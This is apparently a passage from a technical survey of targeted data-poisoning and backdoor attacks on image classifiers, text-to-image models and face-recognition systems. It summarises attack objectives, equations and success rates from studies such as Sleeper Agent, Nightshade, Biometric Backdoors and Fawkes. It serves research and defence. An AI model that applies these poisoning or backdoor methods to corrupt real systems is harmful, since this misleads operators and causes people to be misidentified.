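In the basic version, the attacker takes ordinary images from the subgroup, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. A person who checked the labels could spot the errors, so this is not clean-label poisoning. But the attacker needs no access to the victim's training data and doesn't have to optimize any pixels. Jagielski and colleagues set the number of poisons relative to the number of clean training images in the subgroup, so a rate of 1 means one poison per clean image.

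In one experiment, researchers divided CIFAR-10 into 100 clusters and attacked a large network that had been trained on ImageNet. The victim then trained all the network's layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a poisoning rate of 1, the error rate in the most affected cluster rose by 73.8 points with 126 poisons, about 0.5% of the training set. The average rise across the five most affected clusters was 61.6 points, with an average collateral damage of 1.3 points. Halving the number of poisons reduced the average rise for the worst five to 29.4 points, while doubling it raised the average only to 62.7.

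Poisoning did about half as much damage to a smaller network trained from scratch, 32.7 points over its five worst clusters. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger networks may learn boundaries more specific to each subgroup. If so, a larger network makes it easier to poison a subgroup without affecting the rest of its class.

The attack needs few poisons because they compete mainly with the clean images of the subgroup, not with the whole training set. Jagielski and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised learner that decides the label of each subgroup separately. If the training set has *n* examples in *k* subgroups, some attack with at most *n*/*k* poisons makes the learner less than 50% likely to return the model it would have learned from clean data. The smallest subgroup has at most *n*/*k* examples, so the attacker can add a mislabeled example for each clean one.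 Real networks don't separate subgroups so completely, and no subgroup in the experiments fell to zero accuracy, even with twice as many poisons as clean images.

### The network's subgroups and ours

Subgroups are easiest to poison when their images lie close together in the victim model's features. When Jagielski and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10 images by their raw pixels, attacks on the small network raised error by an average of 18.7 points in the five worst-hit groups. Grouping by the last layer's features raised this to 32.7 points, and the damage increased with each layer in between except one.

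Groups defined by age and race were harder to attack than clusters. In a test on face photographs, a model with frozen features classified gender, and the attacker used two poisons per clean image. Attacks raised error in the five worst groups by an average of 19.2 points when the groups were defined by age and race, and by 33.5 points when they were clusters. Attacks on clusters were also weaker when the attacker found the clusters using features from a different network. For the large CIFAR-10 model, average damage to the five worst clusters then fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points.

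A subgroup with a familiar name, such as one species, is therefore easy to poison only if the network also represents its members similarly. All these figures are for the worst-hit groups, and other groups may have been harmed much less. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that the damage still varied widely across many subgroups in a dataset of census records when the attacker used stronger methods than changing labels.

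### Poisoning a whole class

To affect a whole class, an attacker has to overcome the influence of all the class's clean images without affecting similar classes. Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, tried to make a network stop recognising trucks without damaging the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. The victim updated every layer of the already trained network on 1,000 further images, and the attacker controlled half of those images and could choose their labels.

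Changing labels alone did not work well. When Zhao and Lao labeled the poisoned trucks as airplanes, accuracy on trucks fell by only 8.01 points. When they changed the labels of poisoned images from every class, accuracy on trucks fell by 18.42 points, but accuracy on deer fell by 32.65.

Their method instead alters the pixels of images from every class. It changes the poisoned trucks to raise the network's score for "truck" and lower its score for "airplane", then labels them as airplanes. They reason that training on an airplane label for an image with clear truck features and no airplane features forces the network to extend the airplane region as far as possible. Images from the other nine classes keep their correct labels, and the method strengthens the features of their own class, which helps the network keep classifying them correctly.

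This lowered accuracy on trucks by 51.14 points. The largest loss in any other class was 5.27 points, for deer. Accuracy on cars, the class most similar to trucks, fell by less than one point, but sparing them required poisons that protected cars as well as poisons that attacked trucks. In an ImageNet test with 100 poisoned and 1,000 clean images, accuracy on the attacked class fell by 62 points, although damage to other classes was harder to control.

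Half of the update set is a far larger share than the 1% poisoned in most targeted attacks, and the original training images were not there to counteract the poisons. Another of Zhao and Lao's tests shows how much clean images matter. They updated an ImageNet network on only a single poisoned image, aiming to push every class into one, and accuracy fell from 74.87% to 6.73%. But when Shafahi and colleagues retrained a whole network on one poison together with clean data, even the single target image kept its original class.

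### How a trigger makes an attack general

A backdoor gives the attacker another way to reach a whole class. Instead of relying on what the images already have in common, the attacker adds something to them. In *Sleeper Agent* (2022), Souri, Fowl and colleagues used a small colorful patch as the trigger. They wanted the network to classify images of one class correctly without the patch and to assign them to the poison class with it. Their objective was to minimize

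$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x+p;\theta),\,y_t)\big]$$

where *D*ₛ is the distribution of images in the attacked class, *p* is the patch and *y*ₜ is the poison class. To craft the poisons, they used gradient matching with the average gradient of many patched images as the target. The poisons themselves carry correct labels and don't contain the patch.

Every image in that average contains the patch, and so will every image the attacker later wants misclassified. The patch should make the gradients more alike, which would raise ρ in the earlier calculation for a class whose images otherwise vary a lot.

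The attack succeeded on 85.27% of unseen images carrying the trigger patch when a ResNet-18 was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned. Accuracy on images of the same class without the patch fell only from 92.36% to 91.50%.

The attack also needed few poisons. Its success rate was 24.71% with 50 poisons, 49.76% with 100 and 72.48% with 250. Part of this success came from two improvements to gradient matching: choosing training images with large gradients to alter, and retraining the attacker's model while crafting the poisons. Without them, the attack succeeded on 33.95% of a class's unseen images when they carried the trigger patch. That is close to the 36.25% that Geiping and colleagues achieved on four known images without a trigger, using the same dataset, network, poison budget and pixel limit.

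Depending on the pair of classes, the attack worked on anywhere from a few patched images to almost all of them. Souri and colleagues suggest that the patch is less effective when a large object dominates the picture. The attack is mainly limited by the need to change what the camera sees. The smuggler can put a sticker on the bag, and a person can wear the trigger, like the glasses in Xinyun Chen and colleagues' 2017 attack on face recognition.

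### The designs side by side

| What the attacker aims at | Images tested | Poisons | Wrong labels on poisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | The known image | 500 of 50,000 | No | 90% given the poison class |
| Four random images of one class | The known images | 500 of 50,000 | No | 36.25% given the poison class |
| 30 random images of one class | The known images | 500 of 50,000 | No | 7.2% misclassified |
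| 30 images from one cluster | The known images | 500 of 50,000 | No | 13.4% misclassified |
| One bird species | Unseen photographs | 500 of 50,000 | No | 71.24% given the poison class |
| One cluster | Unseen members | 126 added to 25,000 | Yes | Error up 73.8 points in the worst cluster |
| One class | Unseen members | 500 of 1,000 | Yes, for the attacked class | Accuracy down 51.14 points |
| One class with a trigger | Unseen images with the patch | 500 of 50,000 | No | 85.27% given the poison class |

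The table can't be used to rank targets by difficulty, because the attacks differed in more than their targets. The bird species has a higher success rate than four random images, but Chen and colleagues used a stronger objective and retrained the attacker's model, and the 20 known photographs resembled the test photographs. Even with the older objective, their bird attack reached 59.94%.

The attacks with wrong labels also use a looser measure of success, since any mistake counts, not only classification as the poison class. The 73.8 points come from the worst of 100 clusters, whereas the first four rows and the trigger result are averages over several cases. The class attack updated an existing network on a small set, and the cluster attack started from a network trained on ImageNet, but all the clean-label rows involve networks trained from scratch.

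Some pairs of rows can be compared directly. The first two rows differ in the number of targets, and the next two in how similar the targets are. In both pairs, the attack was more successful when the target images had more in common.

### Concepts in models that link text and images

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt, so an attacker can target a word instead of a set of photographs. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) poisoned such models to draw the wrong thing for a chosen concept, such as a cow whenever the prompt mentions a car. These models train on hundreds of millions of images, but few concern any one concept. In a widely used collection of 600 million captioned images, only 0.1% had captions that mentioned "dog", and more than 92% of nouns appeared with less than 0.04% of the images. As in subpopulation poisoning, the attacker mainly has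 to outweigh the clean examples of one concept. This took 500 to 1,000 poisons when the attacker paired captions with the wrong pictures, but fewer than 100 when the poisons were optimized while still looking like normal pictures.

The effect spread to related concepts that the attacker had not chosen. Poisoning "fantasy art" also changed the pictures generated for "dragon" and for the name of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist. For concepts close in meaning to the poisoned one, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with 100 poisons and 88% with 300. A likely reason is that the model turns each prompt into a list of numbers before drawing, and related words get similar numbers, so a change to what it draws for one word also affects related words.

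Shan and colleagues' poisoning spread much further than the attacks on image classifiers did, but its target was also much broader. Their poisons had to change every picture the model draws for a word, in any scene or style, so the attack already covered many different images before it affected a second word. Their result doesn't show that a poison aimed at one photograph of a dragon would affect other dragons.

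## Why some images of a class are easier to flip than others

Attacks on different images of the same class succeed at very different rates, even when the method and the poison budget stay the same. Xu and colleagues ran 900 attacks on 100 pictures of planes, with an average success rate of 78.94%. But 58.67% of the attacks worked every time, and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time, so the average describes few of them well. If a poison aimed at one plane leaves a second plane unaffected, the effect may not have carried over, or the second plane may resist any poison.

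### How consistently clean models classify an image

Xu and colleagues predict which images will be hard to flip without attacking them. They train *M* clean networks from different starting values and record which class each network gives the image at *N* points during training. The image's score, which they call ergodic prediction accuracy, is the share of correct answers:

$$\text{EPA}(x)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[F(x,\theta_{m,n})=y\big]$$

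Here θ₍m,n₎ stands for the parameters of network *m* at point *n*, *y* is the correct class, and the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An image scores close to 1 if every network classifies it correctly from early on, and lower if the networks keep changing their answer, even when they all end up correct.

For each CIFAR-10 class, the researchers took the 50 highest-scoring images, which were the most consistently classified, and the 50 lowest-scoring. They attacked each image with gradient matching, using all nine poison classes and eight victim networks for each poison class. Among planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-scoring images and 93.83% on the low-scoring ones. Of three cars they tested, one with a score of 0.9988 flipped in 22% of trials, one with 0.6775 in 90%, and one with 0.0275 in 99%.

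Clean networks almost never classified that last car correctly, so some of its flips may have happened even without the poison. In a later analysis, the researchers excluded 1,135 of 9,000 pairings of image and poison class because a clean model already assigned the image to that class. If the comparison of planes includes such pairings, the 93.83% figure is somewhat too high.

Two other tests largely avoid this problem. The first targeted planes that clean networks classified with average confidence above 99.8% at the end of training, and used "bird" as the poison class. Attacks succeeded on 47% of the planes with an average score of 0.996 and on 91% of those with an average score of 0.925. The images' training history predicted how easily they flipped, but their final confidence did not. The second test used frozen features and only images that every clean network classified correctly at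 the end. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 50% of the high-scoring images and 95% of the low-scoring ones, while feature collision succeeded on 1% of the high-scoring images and 28% of the low-scoring ones.

Across 200 randomly chosen plane images, however, the correlation between score and success was only −0.144 under gradient matching, compared with −0.511 under Bullseye Polytope. A linear fit on the score would explain about 2% of the variation in success under gradient matching and 26% under Bullseye Polytope. With 200 images, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.144 about 4% of the time.

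The weak correlation is compatible with the large gap between the extremes if the success rate stays high over most of the range and drops only as the score approaches 1. Results on another network, VGG-13, fit this pattern. For one poison class, gradient matching succeeded on 9% of the high-scoring images, 97% of those in the middle and 100% of the low-scoring ones. The score seems more useful for identifying a small group of resistant images than for ranking the rest.

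The score matters most when the attacker has few poisons. With dogs as targets and a budget of 1%, attacks succeeded on 96% of high-scoring images and 99% of low-scoring ones. At 0.1%, the rates were 26% and 66%. In a separate test, low-scoring images flipped 70% of the time with a budget of 0.1%. High-scoring images flipped only slightly more often, 72.5% of the time, with a budget fifty times as large.

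On TinyImageNet, the score failed to rank images by how easy they were to flip. For one poison class, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of the high-scoring images, 84% of the middle ones and only 25% of the low-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images and the networks' predictions are erratic during training.

### How far an image is from one particular wrong class

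The consistency score ignores which wrong class the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues' poisoning distance, the size of the smallest single gradient step that flips the target, has a separate value for each poison class:

$$\delta=\min\big\{m>0:\ F\big(x^{t},\ \theta-m\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x^{t},y^{\text{adv}};\theta)\big)=y^{\text{adv}}\big\}$$

The search doubles the step size *m* until the target flips, then repeatedly halves the interval between a step that is too small and one that is large enough. On ResNet-18, finding the distances to all nine wrong classes takes 1.3 seconds per image.

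For each of the ten true classes, the researchers compared the poison class that worked best with the one that worked worst. The average distance was larger with the worst poison class for every true class except cats and horses. With ships as targets, for example, it was 0.119 for a poison class with 67% success and 0.085 for one with 93%. The distances of individual images overlap a lot, but among images with similar consistency scores, ranking by distance separated easy targets from hard ones better than ranking by score.

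The distance measures only how much the network must change to flip the target. The same change may flip many other images or none. Checking this would take one more classification per image, but Xu and colleagues apply the calculation only to the target.

### Classes, images and luck

The true class matters too, though perhaps less than the individual image. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) introduced an attack that adjusts the poisons by simulating the next two steps of the victim's training. They tried it on all 100 combinations of poison class and target class in CIFAR-10, ten of which are trivial because the two classes are the same. To limit the computation, they used a tenth of the training data, a 10% budget, five target images per class and two victim networks per image. The attack had some success with every combination, but trucks were the hardest targets and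 frogs the easiest.

The same five trucks were the targets for every poison class, so the ranking may reflect those five pictures instead of trucks in general. Xu and colleagues found planes harder to flip than trucks, but the comparison isn't decisive because they used a different attack and deliberately chose images with extreme scores.

Huang and colleagues then used poisoned frog images to attack 20 plane images. Success varied so much from one plane image to another that they concluded the specific image matters more than the pair of classes.

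Even for a single image, chance plays a large part in whether the attack succeeds. One experiment used 500 poisons crafted against one image of a bird to train 300 victim networks, each from a different random start. About half the networks assigned the bird to the poison class. Five more sets of poisons, crafted separately, produced almost the same split, so the variation came from the victims' training rather than from the crafting. An experiment that trains only one victim per image therefore can't show whether an attack failed because the image is resistant or because of chance.

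### Two ways to be easy

Shafahi and colleagues also succeeded on 70% of the planes that the clean network classified least confidently, compared with 53% of randomly chosen planes. The 53% figure comes from only 30 trials, so chance could explain the gap, although its direction agrees with later work.

Outliers and images close to the decision boundary should be easier to flip than other images of their class. An outlier lies far from most training images, so the boundary can change around it without causing errors elsewhere. If an image is close to the boundary, a small shift in the boundary is enough to put it on the other side.

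An image can be easy to flip because it is near the decision boundary or because it is an outlier in its class. An image near the boundary may flip after any small push toward the poison class, even from a poison aimed at a different image. An outlier can flip without the rest of its class flipping. In the rule for frozen features, an image near the boundary has a small clean score, while an outlier has features that few training images share. Low confidence can indicate either kind, so we can't tell from the success rates alone which planes would flip together.

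### Rare examples and the few images they affect

Research on memorization helps explain why a change near an outlier can stay local. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a typical training set contains many rare ones with a single example each. It may be impossible to infer that example's label from the rest of the data, so a model that ignored the example would probably get similar images wrong if they turned up later. One example isn't enough to tell whether similar images will turn up, so the most accurate strategy is to fit the labels of all such examples, including some that are useless or wrong.

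The theory also assumes "coupling", meaning that a model's predictions for members of the same subpopulation tend to agree. Feldman shows that this holds for linear classifiers in high dimensions if the subpopulations are different enough, and expects it to hold for deep networks too.

In a rare subpopulation, a mislabeled image may be the model's only evidence for how to label similar images. Gradient matching imitates the effect of training on a mislabeled image, so it should flip a rare target and the few images like it without changing the predictions for most of the class.

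Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how far the effect of a single training image extends. They define the influence of training image *i* on test image *j* as

$$\text{infl}(i,j)=\Pr[\,j\text{ correct}\mid i\text{ in training set}\,]-\Pr[\,j\text{ correct}\mid i\text{ removed}\,]$$

where the probabilities cover the randomness of training. Memorization is the influence of a training image on itself. Removing every image in turn would take millions of training runs, so they trained thousands of networks on random 70% samples of the data and compared those that had seen image *i* with those that had not. They then selected pairs from the same class in which the memorization was at least 0.25 and the influence at least 0.15.

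| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most training images in these pairs also influenced only one test image above the threshold. When the researchers removed all the influential training images from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.54 points, and the 888 images accounted for 2.38 of those points, so the removal had little effect on accuracy for the other test images.

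Influences above 0.4 almost always linked near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session. The weaker ones, more than 80% of the total, linked images that looked very similar but mostly came from different sessions. A single rare photograph therefore mainly affected other pictures from its session and a few lookalikes. But these were ordinary training images. The threshold also leaves out small influences, which could add up when an attacker uses 500 poisons.

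When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the final layer, the number of memorized images fell from 18,099 to 38. The frozen features came from a network that had already trained on all the images and had placed even the unusual ones near the rest of their class. Feldman and Zhang still found 457 pairs with high influence, but in most of them the two images did not look alike. With frozen features, a poison may therefore affect images that a person would not think to test.

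Two later studies, neither of which involves poisoning, support the link between memorization and unusual images. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) argues that memorization depends on how atypical an image is, and gives oddly written 3s as an example. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a network trained with a penalty that stopped memorization failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, but did better on some larger classes.

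For each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, *Datamodels* (2022) estimated the smallest set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify that test image on average. Removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough for about half of the test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. Mislabeling training images had a stronger effect than removing them, and 35 well-chosen wrong labels were enough to flip a test image in half of the cases.

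The chosen training images differ for each test image, and the most important ones tend to look like it. Two test images that depend on the same training images should flip together more often than two that don't. People in the study also compared test images with the training images that most affected each one. For about 10% of the test images, a majority recognized a training image from the same scene. A correctly labeled near-copy like this probably makes a target harder to flip, which may explain some of the variation within a class.

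### Attacking the second image directly

A fair test of whether a poison also works on other images has to separate how far its effect spreads from how hard each image is to flip. Suppose a poison aimed at car A makes 20% of victim networks misclassify car B and 20% misclassify car C. In the table, the success rates of direct attacks are from two of the cars Xu and colleagues tested, and the other rates are invented.

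| Tested image | Clean networks giving the poison class | Success of car A's poison | Success of a direct attack | Carry-over share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car B | 0% | 20% | 22% | 91% |
| Car C | 15% | 20% | 99% | 6% |

The last column compares what car A's poison adds with what a direct attack adds:

$$\text{carry-over share}=\frac{\text{success of the other image's poison}-\text{clean rate}}{\text{success of a direct attack}-\text{clean rate}}$$

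The poison made for car A works almost as well on car B as one made for car B. It has almost no effect on car C, which networks trained on clean data often misclassify anyway. The 20% success rate does not show this difference.

A fair comparison requires both attacks to use the same poison class, budget, network and training procedure. It would also help to record whether the second image flips in the same networks as the target, since the target may flip in only half of them.

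Testing a victim network on more images can take little extra work, because a trained network needs very little computation to classify each one. If researchers attack 100 planes separately and test every victim on all 100, they get a table of 10,000 success rates. The 100 rates on the diagonal measure direct attacks, and the rest measure how well each attack carries over to the other planes. Xu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues ran the kind of attacks needed for such a table, but they report only the diagonal.

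No study appears to have published the whole table, either for fully trained networks or for photographs of one object. Aghakhani and colleagues found that a poison made from one view of a car failed on about two thirds of the other views, but they did not attack each of those views separately, so poisons made specifically for some of them might also have failed.

In the dog-and-fish experiment of Shafahi and colleagues, every test image flipped under its own poison, so resistance to flipping can't explain why nearly all of them kept their class under a poison aimed at another image.

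### Mirroring the target

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how much a poison depends on the exact picture by mirroring the target image after training. The success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of the convex polytope attack fell from 88% to 40%. The researchers did not make poisons aimed at the mirrored pictures, but the drop is unlikely to be due to those pictures being harder to attack. Planes and cars face left about as often as right, so the mirrored pictures should on average be about as easy to attack as the originals.

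Even the 7% may overstate the effect of feature collision, because the clean networks in that test already misclassified 26% of test images. If those errors fell evenly across the nine wrong classes, the networks would assign about 3% of random images to any given poison class without an attack.

Most image classifiers train on mirrored copies of their images, but the victim networks in both attacks did not. Networks that had might treat the original and mirrored targets more alike. The feature-collision poisons also contained a faint overlay of the target facing the original way, which may be why mirroring the target reduced that attack's success more. A poison could do better on some new photographs than on the mirrored one, because a photograph taken from a few degrees to one side can resemble the target more closely than the mirror image does. The mirrored results may therefore not be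 an upper limit on success with new photographs, as Schwarzschild and colleagues present them.

### Success rates that depend on the test

Other changes to the experiment lowered success as much as mirroring did. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created the original test of each attack, then changed one part of it at a time and ran 100 trials of each version.

| Version of the test | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
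|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 88% |
| Training images rescaled and randomly edited | 42% | 37% |
| Pixels may shift by only 8 steps | 7% | 80% |
| Victim uses a different network design from the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Feature extractor trained on a separate dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Only the pair of classes used in the original paper | 80% | 83% |

They say that success depends heavily on the pair of classes, but the results in the last row differ only modestly from those for random pairs in the first row. The drop for the convex polytope attack could be due to chance. The other changes had much larger effects, and one of them made the convex polytope attack stronger.

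Success rates also changed with the size of the training set, even when the poison budget stayed at 1%. As the training set grew from 500 images to 50,000, and the number of poisons from 5 to 500, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%. The success rate of a direct attack in one study therefore can't serve as the comparison for a carry-over test in another, even if both altered the same share of the data.

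## Face recognition: one photo or the whole person

A poison aimed at a face recognition camera has to work on new photos of a person, because the camera takes a new one at each visit. Papers on targeted poisoning often mention faces but seldom include tests on them. Shafahi and colleagues, for example, described controlling how a face recognition system identifies a chosen person, but tested their attack on pictures of animals and airplanes.

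### How a face system decides

Some face systems are classifiers, with one output for each person on a fixed list, and assign every photo to somebody on that list. Larger systems usually compare photos instead. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard terms "gallery" for the stored photos of known people and "probe" for a new photo of somebody the operator wants to identify. The system turns all of these photos into features and looks for the gallery photos nearest to the probe. Verification, which unlocks phones, checks a new photo against only one claimed identity. It accepts the photo if its features are close enough to the user's template, which is the set of features stored for that user.

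Comparison works even for people who weren't in the training data, because developers train the feature extractor to place photos of the same person close together and photos of different people far apart. One common loss function, the triplet loss, takes three photos at a time, pulling two photos of one person together and pushing a photo of somebody else away.

### What this could do to a poison's reach

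No study appears to have measured how this kind of training affects a targeted poison, so what follows is reasoning, not a test result.

Suppose a system names the person in the gallery photo nearest to the probe, and the gallery contains *k* correctly labeled photos of Anna. An attacker alters a gallery photo of Beth so that its features exactly match those of another photo of Anna, the target, as in feature collision. The system will identify the target as Beth because the altered photo is at distance zero. It will misidentify a new photo of Anna only if the altered photo is nearer to it than all *k* correct photos are.

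If the target is a typical photo of Anna, each of the *k* + 1 candidates is equally likely to be the nearest. With *m* poisons, each matched to a different photo of Anna, the chance that a new photo is misidentified is

$$\frac{m}{m+k}$$

provided that photos of other people are farther away.

| Correct photos of Anna in the gallery | One poison | Ten poisons matched to ten photos |
|---|---|---|
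| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% |
| 60 | 1.6% | 14% |

Ten poisons matched to the same photo would do no better than one, since they would all lie at the same point.

The formula doesn't depend on how tightly Anna's photos cluster, because shrinking all the distances equally leaves their order unchanged. But a real poison rarely matches its target exactly. If training pulls Anna's photos together and the poison stays slightly off to one side, a new photo of her will usually be nearer to the correct photos than to the poison, so the poison works on fewer new photos. If the gallery contains no correct photos of Anna, the poison only has to be nearer than photos of other people, and tight clustering makes it work on more new photos. The car experiments of Chen, Zhao and colleagues resembled this case, since the victim's training data contained no clean photos of the target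 car. A face system that already has correct photos of a person should be harder to fool on new ones.

Face verification compares a new photo only with the stored photos of the person it is claimed to show, so photos of other people don't compete for the match. If the system accepts any photo close enough to one stored photo, and an altered photo with Anna's features gets into Beth's template, it will accept most photos of Anna as Beth, because the designers chose the threshold so that two photos of one person would usually pass.

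A classifier with frozen features should behave more like the crowded gallery. Correctly labeled photos of Anna constrain its boundary, so the poison should mainly affect photos that share the target photo's particular details, such as its lighting or the tilt of her head.

### Five mislabeled copies of one photo

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Xinyun Chen and colleagues attacked a face classifier using a single photo. They trained a DeepID network from scratch on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They picked one frame at random as the "key" and a different person as the poison class. The poisons were five copies of the key, each with random noise of up to 5 steps on the 255-step pixel scale, labeled as the other person. The labels were wrong, so this was not clean-label poisoning.

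After training, the model assigned the poison class to the key itself and to 20 new noisy copies of it, with confidence close to 100%, in each of ten repetitions. Five poisons were also enough against VGG-Face, a network whose earlier layers stayed frozen.

The noise was meant to represent the differences between cameras, but it is a weak substitute for a second photo. It changes each pixel independently, so most of it cancels out when the network's filters add up many pixels at a time. A new angle or different lighting changes whole regions together. The test therefore uses images that barely differ, in the ways that matter to the network, from the original photo.

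Xinyun Chen and colleagues say the goal is to make the model misidentify one man's "face photos", but they report no results for his other photos. When they used a different image as the key, the success rate was 0%. They don't say whether that image showed the same person, so we can't tell from this result whether the attack works on other photos of him.

Overall accuracy can't show whether the poisoning affected other photos of the key's subject either. The clean model classified 97.83% of the test set correctly, and the poisoned models classified between 97.50% and 97.85% correctly. The test set had ten photos of each person, 12,830 in total. If all ten photos of the key's subject had changed class, accuracy would have fallen by less than 0.08 percentage points, which is well within the variation between runs.

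The effect was probably narrow. The dataset averages more than 450 frames per person, from about two videos each. The training data therefore probably included many correctly labeled frames that looked much like the key, and a model that fitted both those frames and the five poisons had to distinguish between them. Xinyun Chen and colleagues say that their method is meant to affect a narrow range of images around one photo, and that this is why it needs so few poisons. To make the model assign the poison class to any face wearing a certain pair of sunglasses, they needed 57 poisons for a success rate of about 90%.

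### What the physical trials tested

The same researchers also photographed five friends from five angles, once in sunglasses and once in reading glasses, which gave them 50 photos straight from a camera. With five poisons per attack, the attack succeeded whichever photo they used as the key. But they made a separate attack for each photo and didn't report whether poisons made from a frontal photo worked on the same friend's profile, although they had the photos to check.

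Their other physical trials did test new photos, with the glasses as the trigger. They trained the model on mislabeled photos of four friends wearing the glasses, plus digitally edited pictures, and tested it on the fifth friend. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for two of the friends to be misidentified in all five photos. The other three were never misidentified in all five, even with 200. With reading glasses, 80 poisoned images were enough for every friend to be misidentified from at least one of the five angles. The training data did not include the tested friend's face, so the attack worked because of the glasses, not because two photos of the same person looked alike.

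### Systems that keep learning a face

Phones have to recognise owners who have grown a beard or are in bad light. Some therefore add newly accepted photos to the owner's template, and an attacker can try to exploit this. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) studied an attacker who wants a device to accept the attacker's face as well as the owner's.

The attacker can't edit the template and has only one photo of the owner. They wear colored glasses designed to move their features close enough to the owner's for the system to accept and store a photo of them. Each stored photo extends the accepted region a little toward the attacker's real face, so the next pair of glasses can disguise that face less. Eventually the system accepts the attacker without glasses. This isn't clean-label poisoning either, because the stored photos show the attacker but count as the owner's.

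To deal with variation between photos, Lovisotto and colleagues designed each pair of glasses for a whole batch of the attacker's photos:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,\big\|f(x_i\oplus\delta)-f(y)\big\|+\text{NPS}(\delta)+V(\delta)$$

Here *xᵢ* ⊕ δ is the attacker's photo number *i* with the glasses δ drawn on, *y* is the photo of the owner and *f* is the feature extractor. The weight *dᵢ* measures how much the photo's distance from the owner differs from the batch average, so the search concentrates on photos that the glasses affect unusually strongly or weakly. The last two terms penalize colors that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. The batch contained up to 50 front-facing photos, on the assumption that attackers can control how they face the camera.

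The researchers digitally drew the glasses on existing photos and simulated 1,000 attacker-owner pairs. Each template started with ten photos of the owner. An attack succeeded if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's photos without glasses. The table gives the range across three networks when the system weighted all stored photos equally.

| How the system compares a new photo | After 1 stored poison | After 3 | After 10 |
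|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the stored photos | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the nearest stored photo | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| With a boundary fitted around the stored photos | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The large difference between the first two rows fits the geometry. If each stored poison had exactly the attacker's features, one poison among ten genuine photos would move the average only 9% of the way toward the attacker, and ten would move it halfway. A system that looks for the nearest stored photo needs only one close enough match, so a single stored poison was often enough for it to accept more than half of the attacker's photos, as the reasoning about verification would suggest.

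Even so, the published algorithm measures success on the same photos used to design the glasses, so this is not a clean test of whether the glasses work on other photos. The researchers suggest that an attacker could hold back some photos for testing and include more poses and lighting conditions, but they did not do this in their evaluation. An attacker seen from the side might have much less success.

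Ten poisons could affect most of the attacker's frontal photos while hardly affecting anyone else's. The system still accepted the owner, and it accepted other people only slightly more often than before, mainly when it used a fitted boundary.

### A different network stops the attack earlier

Success fell sharply when the attacker designed the glasses on one network and the device used another. Lovisotto and colleagues describe the drop as tenfold in most cases, but the average across all the combinations they report fell from about 90% to 14%, closer to sixfold. Individual results after the drop ranged from 5% to 30%. Success fell sharply even when only the training data differed. Glasses designed on FaceNet succeeded in 77% to 95% of pairs against the same network, and in 22% to 27% against a FaceNet trained on other photos.

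These failures are little evidence about carry-over to the attacker's other photos, because the obstacle was cross-model transfer. In 85% of the pairs, the device never accepted a photo with the glasses, so no poison entered the template. In only 2%, the device stored some poisons, but too few for the attack to succeed within ten attempts.

Lovisotto and colleagues also propose a defense, which checks whether successive additions to the template move in the same direction. It detected over 99% of attacks by the time the second poison was stored. The most common false alarms came from owners who wore glasses, especially sunglasses, because these shifted their features in a consistent direction. One person's photos with a mustache also formed a separate cluster. Training only partly groups a person's photos together, so a poison aimed at a bare-faced photo may fail on photos of the same person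 in sunglasses.

### People who alter their own photos

Some people want face recognition to fail on every photo of them. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, built a tool for this and explain why existing clean-label attacks were unsuitable: those attacks affect one preselected image, while privacy requires the system to misidentify any current or future photo of the user. (Shan also led the later work on Nightshade.)

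Fawkes makes small changes, called cloaks, to the photos that users post online. For each photo *x*, it picks a photo *x*_T of a very different-looking person and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x\oplus\delta)\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad|\delta|<\rho$$

where Φ is the feature extractor, δ is the cloak and ρ limits how visible it is. Mathematically, this is very close to feature collision, but it changes the training data in a different way. In an ordinary targeted attack, the attacker alters photos of Beth to resemble one photo of Anna, and Anna's own photos remain in the training set with correct labels. With Fawkes, Anna alters her own photos. The model learns that "Anna" belongs in a distant part of feature space, and no photo labeled "Anna" remains where her real face lies. A new photo of her then goes to whoever is nearest. In terms of the gallery example,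 cloaking reduces *k* to zero, whereas a targeted poison leaves *k* as it was and adds one competitor.

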